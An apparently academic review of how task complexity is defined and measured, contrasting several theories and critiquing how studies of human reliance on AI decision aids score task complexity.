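Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed to explain learning, starts from the limits of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. An element is anything the person has to process or learn. Under Sweller's 1994 definition, quoted in the reference note *Element interactivity*, elements interact if "they must be assimilated simultaneously" and don't interact if a person can take them in one after another. Individual words of a foreign language have low element interactivity, since a learner can memorise each one without the rest. The figures that decide whether a loan is affordable have higher element interactivity, since a loan officer can't tell much from a monthly payment of 900 euros without comparing it with the applicant's income and other debts.

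The number of interacting elements in a task depends on what the person already knows. IEEE's *Cognitive load* gives the example of a chess position that fills a novice's working memory but is a single familiar chunk for a master. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, by Ouhao Chen, Fred Paas and John Sweller, explains that a researcher can count the interacting elements in the material but can only estimate what the learner knows, from a teacher's judgement or a knowledge test. Chen (2023), in *Using Element Interactivity to Measure the Complexity of Learning Tasks*, criticises measures from other fields for ignoring the learner's expertise. Wood left expertise out deliberately, so the disagreement is mainly about what the measure is for.

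Beckmann and Goode also count only the cues a person must process in parallel, but they exclude the person's knowledge. In their view, a chess position is equally complex for a novice and a master, though the master finds it easier. They attribute complexity to the task and to the situation in which people do it, which includes how a screen displays the information.

One definition of complexity, developed for computer simulations in which a player changes some inputs and watches the outputs respond, depends on the player's goal. If the player is exploring the system to learn what each input does, the measure is the largest number of outputs that any one input affects. If the player is trying to steer the system to a target and needs to know which inputs will move a given output, the measure is the largest number of inputs that any one output depends on. The total number of variables is misleading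 in both cases, because the player deals with them a few at a time.

Beckmann and Goode used existing data from 294 students to test the claim about steering, excluding seven who did not finish. Each student received some instruction about one of four systems and then had seven rounds to bring its outputs to set levels. The last column compares the students' success with that of the reference group, as a standardised coefficient adjusted for what they knew about their system. Positive numbers mean better control.

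| System | Inputs and outputs | Links between them | Control compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 and 3 | 6 | n/a |
| Fewer links | 3 and 3 | 3 | +0.65 |
| Double size | 6 and 6 | 12 | −0.06, not significant |
| One extra link | 3 and 3 | 7 | +0.13 |

Doubling the variables and links made no detectable difference to students' performance, which is good evidence against using system size to measure complexity for this task. The evidence for Beckmann and Goode's own measure is weaker. By that measure, students should have done worse with the system that had one extra link, because one of its outputs depended on more inputs than any output in the reference system, but they did slightly better.

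Other researchers still increase complexity by adding variables. *Information-Reduction Ability Assessment in the Context of Complex Problem-Solving* (2025) justifies this by the number of input combinations a person could try, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for n inputs, or 7 for three inputs and 15 for four. The argument is more convincing for exploring a system than for steering one, because an explorer has to choose what to try. But even an explorer can find out what each input does by changing one at a time, which takes only one trial per input, so the number of combinations exaggerates the work required.

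The situation can affect how people approach a task even when the system and the instructions stay fixed. *Beyond Psychometrics*, a 2017 follow-up to Beckmann and Goode's framework, describes a test in which changing only the labels on a system's variables produced systematic differences in how people explored it. A study that replaces "income" and "debt" with "variable A" and "variable B" may therefore change the task in a way that researchers cannot detect by counting cues.

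### Three tasks compared

The definitions differ most clearly on three tasks. The first is adding fifty unrelated numbers on paper. The second is a chess problem with five pieces on the board, where only one first move lets White force checkmate in five moves. The third is choosing between two similar pairs of headphones when either will do.

| Definition | Fifty numbers | Chess problem | Headphones |
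|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | High: fifty cues | Lower: few cues, few required moves | Very low: one act, no comparison required |
| Campbell | Low: no attribute present | High on paths, low on the rest | High for a shopper with conflicting wishes, low if either pair will do |
| Liu and Li | High on size only | High on relationships and action complexity | High on ambiguity, perhaps on unreliability |
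| Gill and Hicks | Little discretion: every method needs all the numbers | Little discretion: most moves fail | Great discretion: a coin toss avoids the comparison |
| Element interactivity | Low for anyone who can add | High for a novice, low for a master who knows the pattern | Low with a coin toss, higher with a comparison |
| Beckmann and Goode | Low: running total and next number | High for novice and master alike | Low as instructed, higher if the shopper must justify the choice |
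| Hærem and colleagues | Low if the additions are one repeated act | High: a branch for every reply | High if shoppers use many methods |

Adding the fifty numbers scores 50 on Wood's component index, but the person only has to keep two numbers in mind at a time. The number of paths through the task also depends heavily on what counts as a distinct act. There is one path if "add the next number" is a single repeated act, but about 3 × 10⁶⁴, one for each possible order of the numbers, if adding each number is a separate act. The second figure is implausibly high as a measure of a sum's complexity. Campbell's account avoids this problem because every order gives the same total, so the person doesn't have to search for a good path.

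For the chess problem, component complexity is 5 if finding the solution is one act that uses five pieces, and 25 if each of White's five moves is an act that uses all five. Both are well below 50. Wood counts only the acts needed for the product, so these figures miss most of a chess player's effort, which goes into moves that turn out to be wrong. If each side has ten legal moves at every turn, there are a billion possible sequences of White's five moves and Black's four replies. If Black counts as an actor, the solution has up to 10,000 paths, because White has one correct move at each turn but must be ready for any of Black's ten replies. Campbell's uncertainty is absent, however unsure the player feels, because a forced checkmate works against every reply.

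Counting paths from observed behaviour can give an easy task a high complexity score. When shoppers choose headphones, some will read reviews, some will compare battery life and some will toss a coin, so the researcher records many paths. They take so many paths because the task doesn't require them to do anything demanding.

### Which disagreements would change an experiment

Some of these disputes are about words. Gill and Hicks would say that the shopper who tosses a coin has used discretion to make the task less complex, while a follower of Wood would say that the task never required a comparison if either choice will do. An experimenter can make the two views agree by specifying what makes a choice good and rewarding participants for it. The dispute over the chess master is also partly about words. Everyone agrees that the master has less to work out, and the dispute is over whether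 to call the position less complex or just easier for the master. That choice has one practical consequence, because a researcher who uses element interactivity must find out what participants know before scoring a task's complexity for them.

An experiment could test whether to count all the cues or only those a person needs to consider together. Two groups of participants would get loan files with the same twelve figures, and both would need all twelve. In one group, each figure would have a fixed limit, and participants would refuse the loan if any figure broke its limit. In the other, the acceptable level of one figure would depend on others, so that a given debt would be fine for someone with a high income and a permanent job but not for someone on a short contract. If the groups did equally well and used AI advice in the same way, the total number of cues may be a good enough measure.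 If the second group did worse, that would support Beckmann and Goode and the cognitive load theorists, because a count of cues would miss the difference between the two tasks.

An experimenter could also compare requiring officers to make their assessments in a fixed order with letting them choose the order, while keeping the file and the AI's advice the same. The fixed order raises complexity by Wood's coordinative index but lowers it by the number of paths. Campbell's uncertainty would have to be varied separately, for example by using applicants whose repayment is harder to predict from the same figures.

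Unless a task is designed to separate the definitions, one that is complex under one definition is usually complex under the others. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, scores based on Wood, Campbell, and Liu and Li tended to rise together, although element interactivity was only weakly related to them. Many experimenters also change several features at once. *Better together?*, an experiment from March 2026, asked people to assign students to rooms. The simple version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and the complex version had eight students, six rooms and eight constraints. If any student can go in any room, the number of possible arrangements rises from 4⁶ = 4,096 to 6⁸, about 1.7 million, before the constraints rule any out. The complex version also has more cues and more constraints to reconcile.

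The second version is more complex by almost any definition, so it is a sensible choice for a researcher who only wants an easier and a harder task. But if people did worse on it, researchers could not tell whether the extra cues, the extra paths or the constraints caused the difference. Participants also had less practice on the complex version, because they completed six simple tasks but only three complex ones to keep the total time similar.

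## Complexity, difficulty, uncertainty and workload

People with less practice usually find a task harder, but in Wood's account the task is no more complex for them. Researchers often don't distinguish difficulty from complexity. Raees and Papangelis, for instance, use the two terms interchangeably. Some studies also use uncertainty, mental workload or stakes as a proxy for complexity, although each can change while complexity stays the same.

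### Four things that vary separately from complexity

Task difficulty is how hard a task is for a particular person, judged by how hard it feels to them or by the errors they make. Task uncertainty is the extent to which the information needed to make the right decision is missing, unreliable or only probable. Mental workload is the mental effort a person uses. Stakes are what the person or others could gain or lose.

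| Compared with complexity | Complex task, but low on this | Simple task, but high on this |
|---|---|---|
| Felt difficulty | a long mortgage check, for an officer who has done it a thousand times | a short subtraction, for a young child |
| Uncertainty | a payroll calculation with forty figures and fixed rules | a bet on a coin toss |
| Mental workload | a thick loan file, for an officer who just copies the AI's answer | adding pairs of numbers as fast as possible for an hour |
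| Stakes | a chess problem solved for fun | pressing the one button that stops a runaway machine |

*Problem Solving As a Sufficient Condition of the Creative Process* (2016) points out that 239 − 14 is trivial for most adults and probably unsolvable for preschoolers, even though the digits and the steps are the same for both.

How difficult a task feels can also be a poor guide to how often people get it wrong. People who predict coin tosses are wrong about half the time, but they don't find the task taxing. A loan officer who lends to new restaurants may find the files easy to read and still misjudge a third of them, because the files don't show which restaurants will fail. A researcher who measures difficulty by errors alone will mistake this uncertainty for difficulty.

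Other researchers besides Campbell have treated uncertainty as a source of complexity. *A Model of the Effects of Audit Task Complexity* (Bonner, 1994) describes an experiment by Simnett and Trotman in which auditors estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt. Some predicted one year ahead and others two, and the available information predicted bankruptcy less well over two years. Simnett and Trotman called this a difference in task complexity. It also counts as one under Bonner's own definition, which covers the clarity of information as well as its amount, and treats a weak relation between cues and outcomes as a lack of clarity. Under Wood's indexes, the two predictions are equally complex if the auditors needed the same cues and steps for both.

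Combining complexity and uncertainty in one score is risky because they can move in opposite directions. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the adviser's knowledge, such as too few past examples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the outcomes themselves, and more examples of the same kind won't reduce it, though another relevant variable might. If a bank adds tax returns to its loan files, its officers have more cues to process but may be able to predict repayment better. Component complexity would then rise while uncertainty fell, and a score that added the two might not change.

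Workload depends on both the task and how much effort the person chooses to make. Figliè and colleagues note that researchers usually treat complexity as one cause of workload. Workload also differs from difficulty, because an officer who finds a file baffling and gives up after a minute has put little effort into it.

People filling in the usual workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *Machine Learning Classification of Physiological Dynamics During Standardized Task-Demand Transitions* (2026) used it to confirm that complex versions of a reading task and a movement task were more demanding than simple ones. But the simple movement task scored higher than the simple reading task on physical demand, effort and frustration, with no significant difference in mental demand. An average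 of the six ratings can therefore rise because a task is physically tiring.

Similar wording can also inflate the correlation between workload and complexity scores. In a study of hospital nurses, *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* (2025), one workload question was whether the shift was "easy or demanding, simple or complex". A separate complexity scale included whether the nurses' tasks had been "simple and not complex". The two scores would probably correlate even if workload and complexity were unrelated, because both questions partly measure complexity.

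Stakes are easier to separate from complexity. A bank can use the same form and checks for a loan of 500 euros and a loan of 50,000. Higher stakes may make an officer more careful, but experimenters can vary people's motivation independently of the task. In *The Impact of Task Complexity, Task Motivation, Decision Support System (DSS) Motivation*, Chan, Song and Yao (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to high or low complexity and to high or low motivation as they used a computer aid to rate and select options. This design let them estimate the effect of each factor.

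### Changing information and missing information

Dynamic complexity and uncertainty are easy to confuse because both can leave a person unsure what to do, but either can occur without the other. A bank officer faces dynamic complexity without uncertainty if the bank adds a check on living costs while she is halfway through a file, and the new rule and the figures it needs appear on her screen immediately. The task has changed, but she has everything she needs to decide. She faces uncertainty without dynamic complexity if the file and the rules stay the same but nobody knows whether the applicant's employer will renew his contract.

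Whether a changing interest rate adds uncertainty as well as work depends on what the loan officer has to decide. If the bank's rule is that repayments must be affordable at today's rate, she only has to redo the calculation when the rate changes. If she has to judge whether the applicant can keep paying for twenty years, a rate that keeps changing also makes her less certain, because she doesn't know what future rates will be.

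An experimenter can vary dynamic complexity alone by showing every change as it happens and scoring each decision against the rules and figures on the screen at that moment. Varying uncertainty alone is harder. For example, deleting an applicant's income removes a cue, which lowers component complexity while raising uncertainty. A better method would be to keep the cue but make it vaguer, for instance by giving income as "between 2,000 and 4,000 euros". Recent trip-planning experiments vary uncertainty separately from complexity.

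### Should the definition leave out the person?

The argument for a person-independent definition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An experiment on complexity needs a manipulation that other researchers can repeat.
2. A person's reaction to a task, such as felt difficulty, effort or errors, is an outcome and not a cause.
3. Complexity must therefore be fixed by the task alone.

The demand for repeatability is reasonable. A researcher in another country can reuse a loan file with twelve cues, but a file chosen because people found it hard may be easy for the new participants. However, this doesn't rule out the interaction view, which holds that complexity depends partly on who does the task and where. A researcher could give the file only to people with a certain score on a test of lending knowledge, and others could repeat this manipulation with the same test, though it would take more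 work and the test might be poor.

People's reactions to a task are outcomes, which is a good reason not to define complexity by them. *Beyond Psychometrics* describes complexity as something a researcher works out in advance from the demands of the task and the situation, and difficulty as a record of how well people coped. Without that separation, complexity couldn't explain why people make errors. But an outcome can also be a cause. If an officer follows the AI because she finds a file hard, her sense of difficulty is both an effect of the file and a cause of her reliance on the AI.

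Expertise is a bigger problem for the argument because it isn't a reaction to the task. A veteran had her twenty years of experience before she opened the file. The two premises exclude only reactions from the definition, so the conclusion doesn't follow without a third premise, that researchers should measure the demands of the task separately from what the person brings to it.

Defining complexity separately from skill has a practical benefit. In Bonner's model, performance gets worse as complexity rises relative to a person's skill and motivation. If a bank's officers start making more mistakes, the files may have become more complex or the bank may have hired less skilled staff, and the remedies are different. If "complexity" already includes skill, the bank can't tell from a rise in complexity which of the two happened.

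Bonner saw no need to settle whether complexity depends on the task alone or also on the person, concluding that both views predict the same performance. Those who define complexity by the task alone usually accept that skill affects how well people process the information. Those who include the person seem to think skill has its effect earlier, by changing how complex the task looks. On either view, skilled people do better on demanding tasks.

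Expertise complicates counting cues, because any count assumes someone who already knows certain things. A follower of Wood can say that a loan file with twelve figures has twelve cues, even for a veteran loan officer who merges them into three familiar patterns. But treating each figure as one cue also assumes some knowledge. The word "restaurant" has ten letters, yet nobody would count it as ten cues, because every loan officer reads it as one word. A child learning to read might have to work through the letters.

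Beckmann and Goode try to exclude the person from their account of complexity by attributing it to the task and the situation. Their follow-up, *Beyond Psychometrics*, shows how hard it is to exclude the person. The experiment gave 240 students a simulated system with three inputs and three outputs. Some students saw the inputs labelled as heat, light and water and the outputs as cherries, leaves and beetles, while others saw only letters. Half of each group had instructions to start by assuming that no input affected any output, and the other half that every input affected every output.

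The aim was to find out whether familiar labels make the task more complex or only more difficult. If clear instructions to test assumptions improved the students' results, the students must already have been able to test them but had not done so. If the instructions made results worse, testing assumptions must itself be more demanding. The paper concludes that starting without preconceptions was more complex with the familiar labels, because students had to suppress what they already believed. Exploring the system methodically also seemed more difficult when students were testing against prior assumptions.

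The paper classifies the labels as part of the situation. But the word "cherries" can only hinder someone who has beliefs about cherry trees, so the effect also depends on what the students knew.

A weaker kind of independence is still possible, and it is enough for most experiments. Researchers can specify a reference person, such as an adult who reads fluently and has never worked in lending, and count the task's cues for that person. The task then has the same complexity score for every participant, other researchers can reproduce the score, and expertise is measured separately.

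### How closely ratings follow complexity

Many studies ask participants how complex or difficult a task was instead of measuring complexity with counts. Maynard and Hakel distinguished objective from subjective complexity in 1997, and later work gives some idea of how closely the two agree.

Calculated and perceived complexity can agree very closely. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), people listened to ten sequences of sixteen sounds and rated how complex each one was. The researchers calculated each sequence's complexity with a formal language for describing patterns. The correlation between the calculated complexity and the average rating was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. This is close to a best case, because averaging removes the disagreements between individuals and professional expertise is of little use in judging a string of sounds.

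Agreement was much weaker in *Cognitive Demands and Emotional Responses in L2 Writing* (2026), where 61 people wrote in a second language. The complex task had more elements and required more reasoning than the simple one, and two experts agreed that it was harder and took more mental effort. On a nine-point scale, the writers rated the difficulty of the simple task at 3.81 and the complex one at 4.53, a difference of only 0.3 standard deviations. They also rated the complex task higher for effort, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084).

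Ratings can also exaggerate a difference. *How a first impression biases cognitive load assessments* (2025) used problems with low, moderate or high element interactivity. People's ratings of mental load differed considerably between the three levels, but they sometimes solved the moderate and high problems about equally often, perhaps because they took longer on the more demanding ones. As the title indicates, first impressions also biased the ratings, so a file may seem harder or easier depending on what came before it.

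*A scrutiny of the relationship between cognitive load and difficulty estimates* (2022) cites many studies in which people found the most complex tasks the most difficult. It also cites one by Jung in which a more complex reading task increased mental load without affecting test scores. Ratings are therefore useful for checking whether participants noticed a change in complexity, as Bonner suggested, but they are a poor measure of its size.

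### Parkes's insolvency experiment

If a task's complexity can differ from how difficult it feels, it matters which of the two leads people to follow advice. Parkes (2017), in *The effect of individual and task characteristics on decision aid reliance*, tested this with 65 novices and 65 experienced practitioners. The participants used a program called Insolve-DG to help them decide what to do about companies in financial trouble. One of the two cases was more complex than the other.

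*Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance* (Parkes, 2010) describes Insolve-DG, a program that asks a series of questions about a company, such as whether there will be enough money to pay the insolvency practitioner's fees. The user finds the answers in the case file. The program, which does not use machine learning, then combines them using a model that three insolvency experts had checked, and recommends either closing the company and selling its assets or letting it trade on.

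Parkes measured how difficult people found the cases and how much they relied on the program. People found the more complex case more difficult, and experienced people found the cases less difficult than novices did. Complexity and expertise both affected reliance, but felt difficulty fully mediated both effects, meaning that neither had a detectable effect of its own once Parkes controlled for difficulty. Neither the order of the cases nor the version of the program made a significant difference. Parkes concluded that difficulty, not complexity, ultimately affects reliance.

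Mediation splits an effect into two parts:

total effect of complexity on reliance = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is how much complexity raises felt difficulty, and b is how much felt difficulty raises reliance when complexity stays the same. Full mediation means the direct effect of complexity on reliance is too small to detect. Suppose the complex case raised felt difficulty by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of felt difficulty raised reliance by 0.28 points. Complexity would then raise reliance by 1.5 × 0.28 = 0.42 points through felt difficulty.

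In this account, complexity does affect reliance, by making the case feel harder, so the conclusion that it has no effect is too strong. A bank that simplified its loan files would still expect its officers to rely on the AI less. The result also means that a novice and a veteran can rely on the AI to different degrees for the same file, because it doesn't feel equally hard to them.

The figure of 0.28 comes from an earlier experiment with the same program. In *Persuasive Decision Support*, Parkes (2012) gave one case to 70 final-year accounting and finance students with no experience of insolvency work. The students read the case and made a decision, then used the program and decided again. Afterwards they filled in a paper questionnaire. Six statements, such as "I followed recommendations made by InsolveDG", measured reliance, three measured felt difficulty, and six measured how useful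 the students found the program.

| Predictor of reliance | Change in reliance, in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Felt difficulty, per point | +0.28 | 0.006 |
| Perceived usefulness, per point | +0.66 | below 0.001 |
| Program suggested answers to intermediate questions | +0.70 | 0.001 |

Each figure is adjusted for the other two predictors, and the three predictors together explain 56% of the variation in reliance (adjusted R²). Usefulness mattered more than difficulty. Because all the students had the same case, complexity could not have caused the differences between them.

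The 2017 experiment supports some links in the chain better than others. Parkes chose the cases, so the difference between them can't result from how people felt. But two cases about different companies may differ in many ways besides complexity, including how vivid the story is and how clear the right decision seems. With only one case at each level of complexity, the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of complexity. Expertise wasn't randomly assigned, so practitioners may also differ from novices in age or attitude to computers.

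The link from difficulty to reliance has the weakest support because nobody manipulated difficulty. People who doubt their own judgement may both find a case harder and follow advice more, without one causing the other. There may also be a direct effect that a sample of 130 people was too small to detect.

The scales in the 2012 experiment raise further doubts, which would also apply to the later result if it used similar scales. One of the three difficulty statements was about spending a lot of time thinking, which is closer to workload than to difficulty. Another was about problems with no apparent solution, which could reflect uncertainty. Students who worked through the program conscientiously might have agreed both that they thought hard and that they used its advice, which would inflate the correlation.

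Bias could also run in the other direction. Chan, Song and Yao (2015) found in *The Moderating Roles of Subjective (Perceived) and Objective Task Complexity* that people perceived a task as less complex when a decision aid was present. If Insolve-DG likewise made the case feel easier, the students who relied on it most would have reported less difficulty afterwards. That would make a positive relationship between difficulty and reliance look weaker, so it can't explain why Parkes found one.

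These experiments measured reliance by self-report, which doesn't show whether people were right to follow the program. Insolve-DG's recommendation depended on the user's answers, so two people with the same file could receive opposite advice. In the case Parkes used in 2010, three insolvency experts recommended closing the company, but the program advised the company to continue trading if a user answered its questions in certain ways. Someone who found the case hard might have given poor answers, received a poor recommendation and then followed it.

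Despite these limits, Parkes's result weakens Bonner's reason for leaving the dispute about definitions open. The two views may predict the same performance, but how hard a task feels could separately affect reliance. For example, two equally skilled officers who disagree about how hard a file is may use the advice differently. The experiment by Chan and colleagues, which recorded how much people used the aid, also supports measuring objective and perceived complexity separately. Using the aid improved performance more when the task was objectively complex, while perceived complexity helped to explain how much people used it.

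There seems to be no direct replication of Parkes's experiment. The closest recent work, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), had 127 people do a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. It varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability between groups, and people consistently benefited less from the advice than an ideal decision-maker would. But because the experiment varied the difficulty of the task itself, it doesn't show whether the feeling of difficulty changes reliance when the task stays the same.

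A direct test of whether felt difficulty makes people follow the AI more often would give everyone the same file and change only how hard it seems. Half the participants could first work through three very easy files and the other half three very hard ones, since first impressions affect later ratings. If the file then seemed harder to one group and that group followed the AI more often, felt difficulty would be a likely cause. The researchers would still have to check that the hard files hadn't tired people out or taught them something useful.

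## How complexity has been measured in studies of human-AI decisions

To test whether complexity changes how people use AI advice, researchers need a score based on the task itself, not on how hard people find it. Wood's indexes provide such a score, but few researchers studying AI advice considered complexity before 2023. That year, Salimzadeh and colleagues adapted the indexes and scored decision tasks from 127 articles. They departed from Wood's account in several places, and some of their scores mean something quite different from his.

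### How the tasks were chosen and scored

The 127 articles are full papers published between January 2019 and August 2022 in eight conferences and journals on human-computer interaction. An initial search returned 5,037 articles. Salimzadeh and colleagues kept those in which people made decisions with help from an AI system and the researchers evaluated the outcome quantitatively. They left out studies of debugging, sketching and creative work, and studies that used only interviews or questionnaires.

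They wrote their scoring rules while reading, and went through 30 articles before settling on a final version.

| Kind of complexity | What adds to the score |
|---|---|
| Component | 1 for each distinct feature a participant can see; 1 each for the AI's prediction, its stated certainty, its track record and an overview of the model; 1 for feedback; usually 1 or 2 for an explanation |
| Coordinative | 1 for each step, with every case a participant works through counting as a step |
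| Dynamic | the gap between the lowest and highest component or coordinative score the task could have |

Tutorials and questionnaires don't count toward the complexity score. If a study had several versions of a task, the score is for the version that tested the main idea, which was usually the most complex.

In one worked example, a person reads seven facts about a defendant, predicts whether the defendant will reoffend within two years, sees the AI's prediction and decides again. The component score is 8, counting the seven facts and the AI's prediction. The coordinative score is 3, counting the first decision, the review of the prediction and the final decision. The dynamic score is 0 because nothing changes during the task.

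Deciding what counts as a cue takes judgement, so the team discussed its rules repeatedly. The paper does not report how often two people scoring the same task agreed. Salimzadeh (2024) released the scores as a public data set in *The Annotation of the Complexity and Diverse Features of Decision Tasks*, so other researchers can check them.

### What the scores look like

Salimzadeh and colleagues cite only three articles in which researchers considered complexity when designing their tasks. Gagan Bansal and colleagues varied how many features people could see, as did Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues compared two levels of complexity.

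| | Component | Coordinative | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range without outliers | 1 to 23 | 1 to 100 | 0 to 6 |
| Mean (standard deviation) | 6.9 (4.3) | 25.1 (25.9) | not given |
| Low | below 5 (33.7% of tasks) | below 5 (25.9%) | 0 |
| Medium | 5 to 9 (40.0%) | 5 to 50 (56.8%) | 1 to 3 |
| High | above 9 (26.2%) | above 50 (17.2%) | 4 or more |
| Outliers | 24 to 132 | 130 to 420 | 12 to 1,890 |

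The mean component score of 6.9 must leave out the outliers, which make up 12% of tasks. If it included them, the standard deviation would be at least 5.9. With the outliers, the mean would be about 9 or higher (0.88 × 6.9 + 0.12 × 24 ≈ 9). The finding that 95% of tasks have a dynamic score between 0 and 2 probably leaves out outliers too, since ten of the paper's 36 example tasks score above 2.

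Studies of the same decision can have very different component scores. Film recommendation studies scored 2, 4, 10 and 28, because some systems showed people far more about their own preferences than others did. Of five studies of predicting reoffending, four had similar scores of 8, 10, 11 and 11. The fifth scored 132, but it also asked people to predict loan defaults, and it showed 18 variables, with scatter plots of how some of them were related.

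Very different tasks can also get the same score. Judging the nutritional content of a meal has the same component score as making a clinical decision about a child, although the clinical decision takes extensive training and could do serious harm if it goes wrong. Wood's account deliberately leaves out expertise and stakes, so two tasks with equal scores may call for different behaviour.

Across the whole set, more than 93% of the low-complexity tasks had low stakes and required no special knowledge, while the most complex tasks tended to have high stakes and need experts. Comparing published results on simple and complex tasks therefore also means comparing low stakes with high stakes, and often amateurs with professionals.

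### Thirty cases or thirty dependent steps

Wood's coordinative index counts how often one act has to come before another. Salimzadeh and colleagues count steps and treat each case as one, so an experiment in which people judge thirty unrelated defendants scores 30. The number of defendants makes no difference under Wood's method, because repeating the same acts adds nothing to the score.

The case-counting rule mostly measures session length. A researcher who doubles the number of cases for more precise results also doubles the score. One of the film studies, with 28 cues and a single step, is in the lowest coordinative class, while a food recommendation study with two cues and 51 steps is in the highest.

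The number of points per case also varies. The worked example gives 3 points for one defendant, but a version with thirty defendants scores 30, or one point per case. A study with fifty bail decisions scores 100, and one with 210 questions about a glass factory scores 420, so both get two points per case.

Cases sometimes depend on one another. If a bank lets a loan officer approve only ten of thirty applications, each approval leaves fewer for the other applicants, so she has to compare them. The quota would raise Wood's index, but the thirty cases would still score 30 on a measure that ignores the dependence between them.

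Figliè and colleagues follow Wood more closely by adding one point for each required link from one act to another. Their task of sending three crews to three machines scores 6, although each participant did it only once. Salimzadeh and colleagues warn that long sessions tire people, so session length still matters, but a study can report it as a number of cases without calling it complexity.

The cut-offs for low, medium and high coordinative scores come from quartiles, so they depend on which studies were in the set. If researchers ran much longer sessions, an experiment with sixty cases could drop from high to medium without changing.

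A similar problem affects the dynamic scores. Many non-zero scores come from studies that let participants choose whether and when to see the AI's recommendation, which makes the number of steps variable. But the task doesn't change while the person is deciding, and seeing the recommendation is optional, so Gill and Hicks's idea of discretion describes this choice better than Wood's dynamic complexity. Dynamic scores also seem to grow with the number of cases. Of the eleven non-zero dynamic scores among the paper's examples, six are exactly half the coordinative score.

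### Counting explanations as cues

Salimzadeh and colleagues count explanations as cues, even though researchers add them to help people. They illustrate this with seven versions of one experiment in which people judge thirty defendants.

| Version | Component | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 0 |
| Demographic information | 13 | 0 |
| Most important features highlighted | 13 | 0 |
| Most important features with their weights | 14 | 0 |
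| Changes to the profile that would reverse the prediction | 14 | 0 |
| Examples of other defendants | 14 | 0 |
| Interactive explanation | 12 | 120 |

Under this rule, adding an explanation changes a task's complexity, and the change is large enough to move a task from one class to another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes experiments in which four variables count as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high. These labels match the cut-offs of Salimzadeh and colleagues as long as the task includes no AI assistance.

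| Features in the file | Without AI | With the AI's prediction | With the prediction and highlighted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, low | 5, medium | 6, medium |
| 8 | 8, medium | 9, medium | 10, high |
| 12 | 12, high | 13, high | 14, high |

If people do worse on the eight-feature file when it has highlighting, a researcher could report that performance fell as complexity rose from medium to high. But complexity rose only because the scoring rule counts highlighting as added complexity. The highlighting might just as well have misled people or led them to stop reading the rest of the file. It would be clearer to score the file without AI and list separately what the AI system adds.

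The interactive version scores 120 for a different reason. Participants can change a defendant's details and watch how the AI's prediction responds. Salimzadeh and colleagues count every combination of features as a potential cue. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, including each feature on its own. Subtracting the n single features, which are already in the component score, leaves the dynamic score:

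2⁷ − 1 − 7 = 128 − 8 = 120

People can make the decision without trying any of the 120 combinations. Wood counts what a task requires, so this optional exploration should add little or nothing to its complexity.

The formula also makes the score very sensitive to the number of features. An eighth feature would raise it from 120 to 247, and ten features would give 1,013. A study of medical image retrieval has a dynamic score of 1,023, which is 2¹⁰ − 1, so the scorers may have forgotten to subtract the ten single features. The mistake, if it is one, would not change the study's rating, because both numbers are far above the cut-off of 4 for high dynamic complexity.

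### Does a memory limit apply to a screen?

Salimzadeh and colleagues base their cut-offs for component scores on the psychologist George Miller's work on short-term memory, which they take to show that an average person can hold five to nine objects in mind. They therefore call tasks with fewer than five cues low in complexity, those with five to nine medium, and those with more than nine high.

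In a typical test of short-term memory, people see or hear a list and have to repeat it once it is gone. But a defendant's profile stays on the screen, so someone who forgets the defendant's age can look at it again. A profile with twelve facts therefore doesn't necessarily exceed the limit of short-term memory.

Memory could still matter when people have to combine facts, for example if the importance of an earlier offence depends on the defendant's age and how long ago it happened. Beckmann and Goode prefer to count the cues processed in parallel, which would suit a memory limit better than counting every cue. In a file of twelve cues, that number could be only two or three.

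Nor can a single cut-off at nine be right for both a beginner and a veteran who groups several facts into one familiar pattern.

The limit probably matters more when information disappears from view, as earlier answers do in a chat, than when a dashboard keeps several charts visible. Figliè and colleagues expected this to make chatbots less helpful on complex tasks, and their chatbot's advantage in mental workload was smaller on the two more complex tasks than on the simplest one. But other differences between chatting and reading charts, such as the effort of checking the chatbot's answers, could explain that result.

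When files stay on screen, Miller's range is little more than a convenient way to label experiments. It puts an experiment with nine cues and one with ten in different classes, though nobody has shown that people's behavior changes between nine and ten cues.

### What the scale leaves out, and why it may still be useful

Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their scale doesn't measure stakes. They saw no way to convert risk into cues or steps. Stakes therefore need a separate measure, which is hard to apply because 67.7% of existing studies didn't specify how risky the task was. The scorers had to judge the risk themselves, and their judgements weren't always consistent. The paper describes nutrition prediction as low-risk in one passage and lists it among the high-stakes domains in another.

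The scale also ignores display format, so a number in a table, a point on a scatter plot and a fact in a paragraph each count as one cue. This is a more serious gap by Wood's standards, because finding a value on a plot can require acts that reading it from a table doesn't. Salimzadeh and colleagues had no basis for estimating how many steps each format takes, so they assumed all formats take the same number.

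The third limit is that leaving out a fact people need lowers the complexity score, even though it makes the decision harder to get right. This happens because the scorers couldn't work out which features each task needed. For the same reason, they counted visible but useless features, which Wood would exclude.

One argument for a common scale of complexity is that without one, nobody can say whether a result about predicting reoffending should apply to recommending films. Researchers often use however many features their data set has and choose the number of cases based on their budget. If they all reported complexity in the same way, readers could at least see how much two tasks differ in complexity.

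That is a good argument for reporting complexity, but a weaker one for assuming that results carry over between tasks with the same score. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that findings on low-complexity tasks can generalise because those tasks are alike in stakes, expertise and type, but they compared the tasks, not the results. Testing this would mean checking whether an effect found on one low-scoring task also appears on another with the same score.

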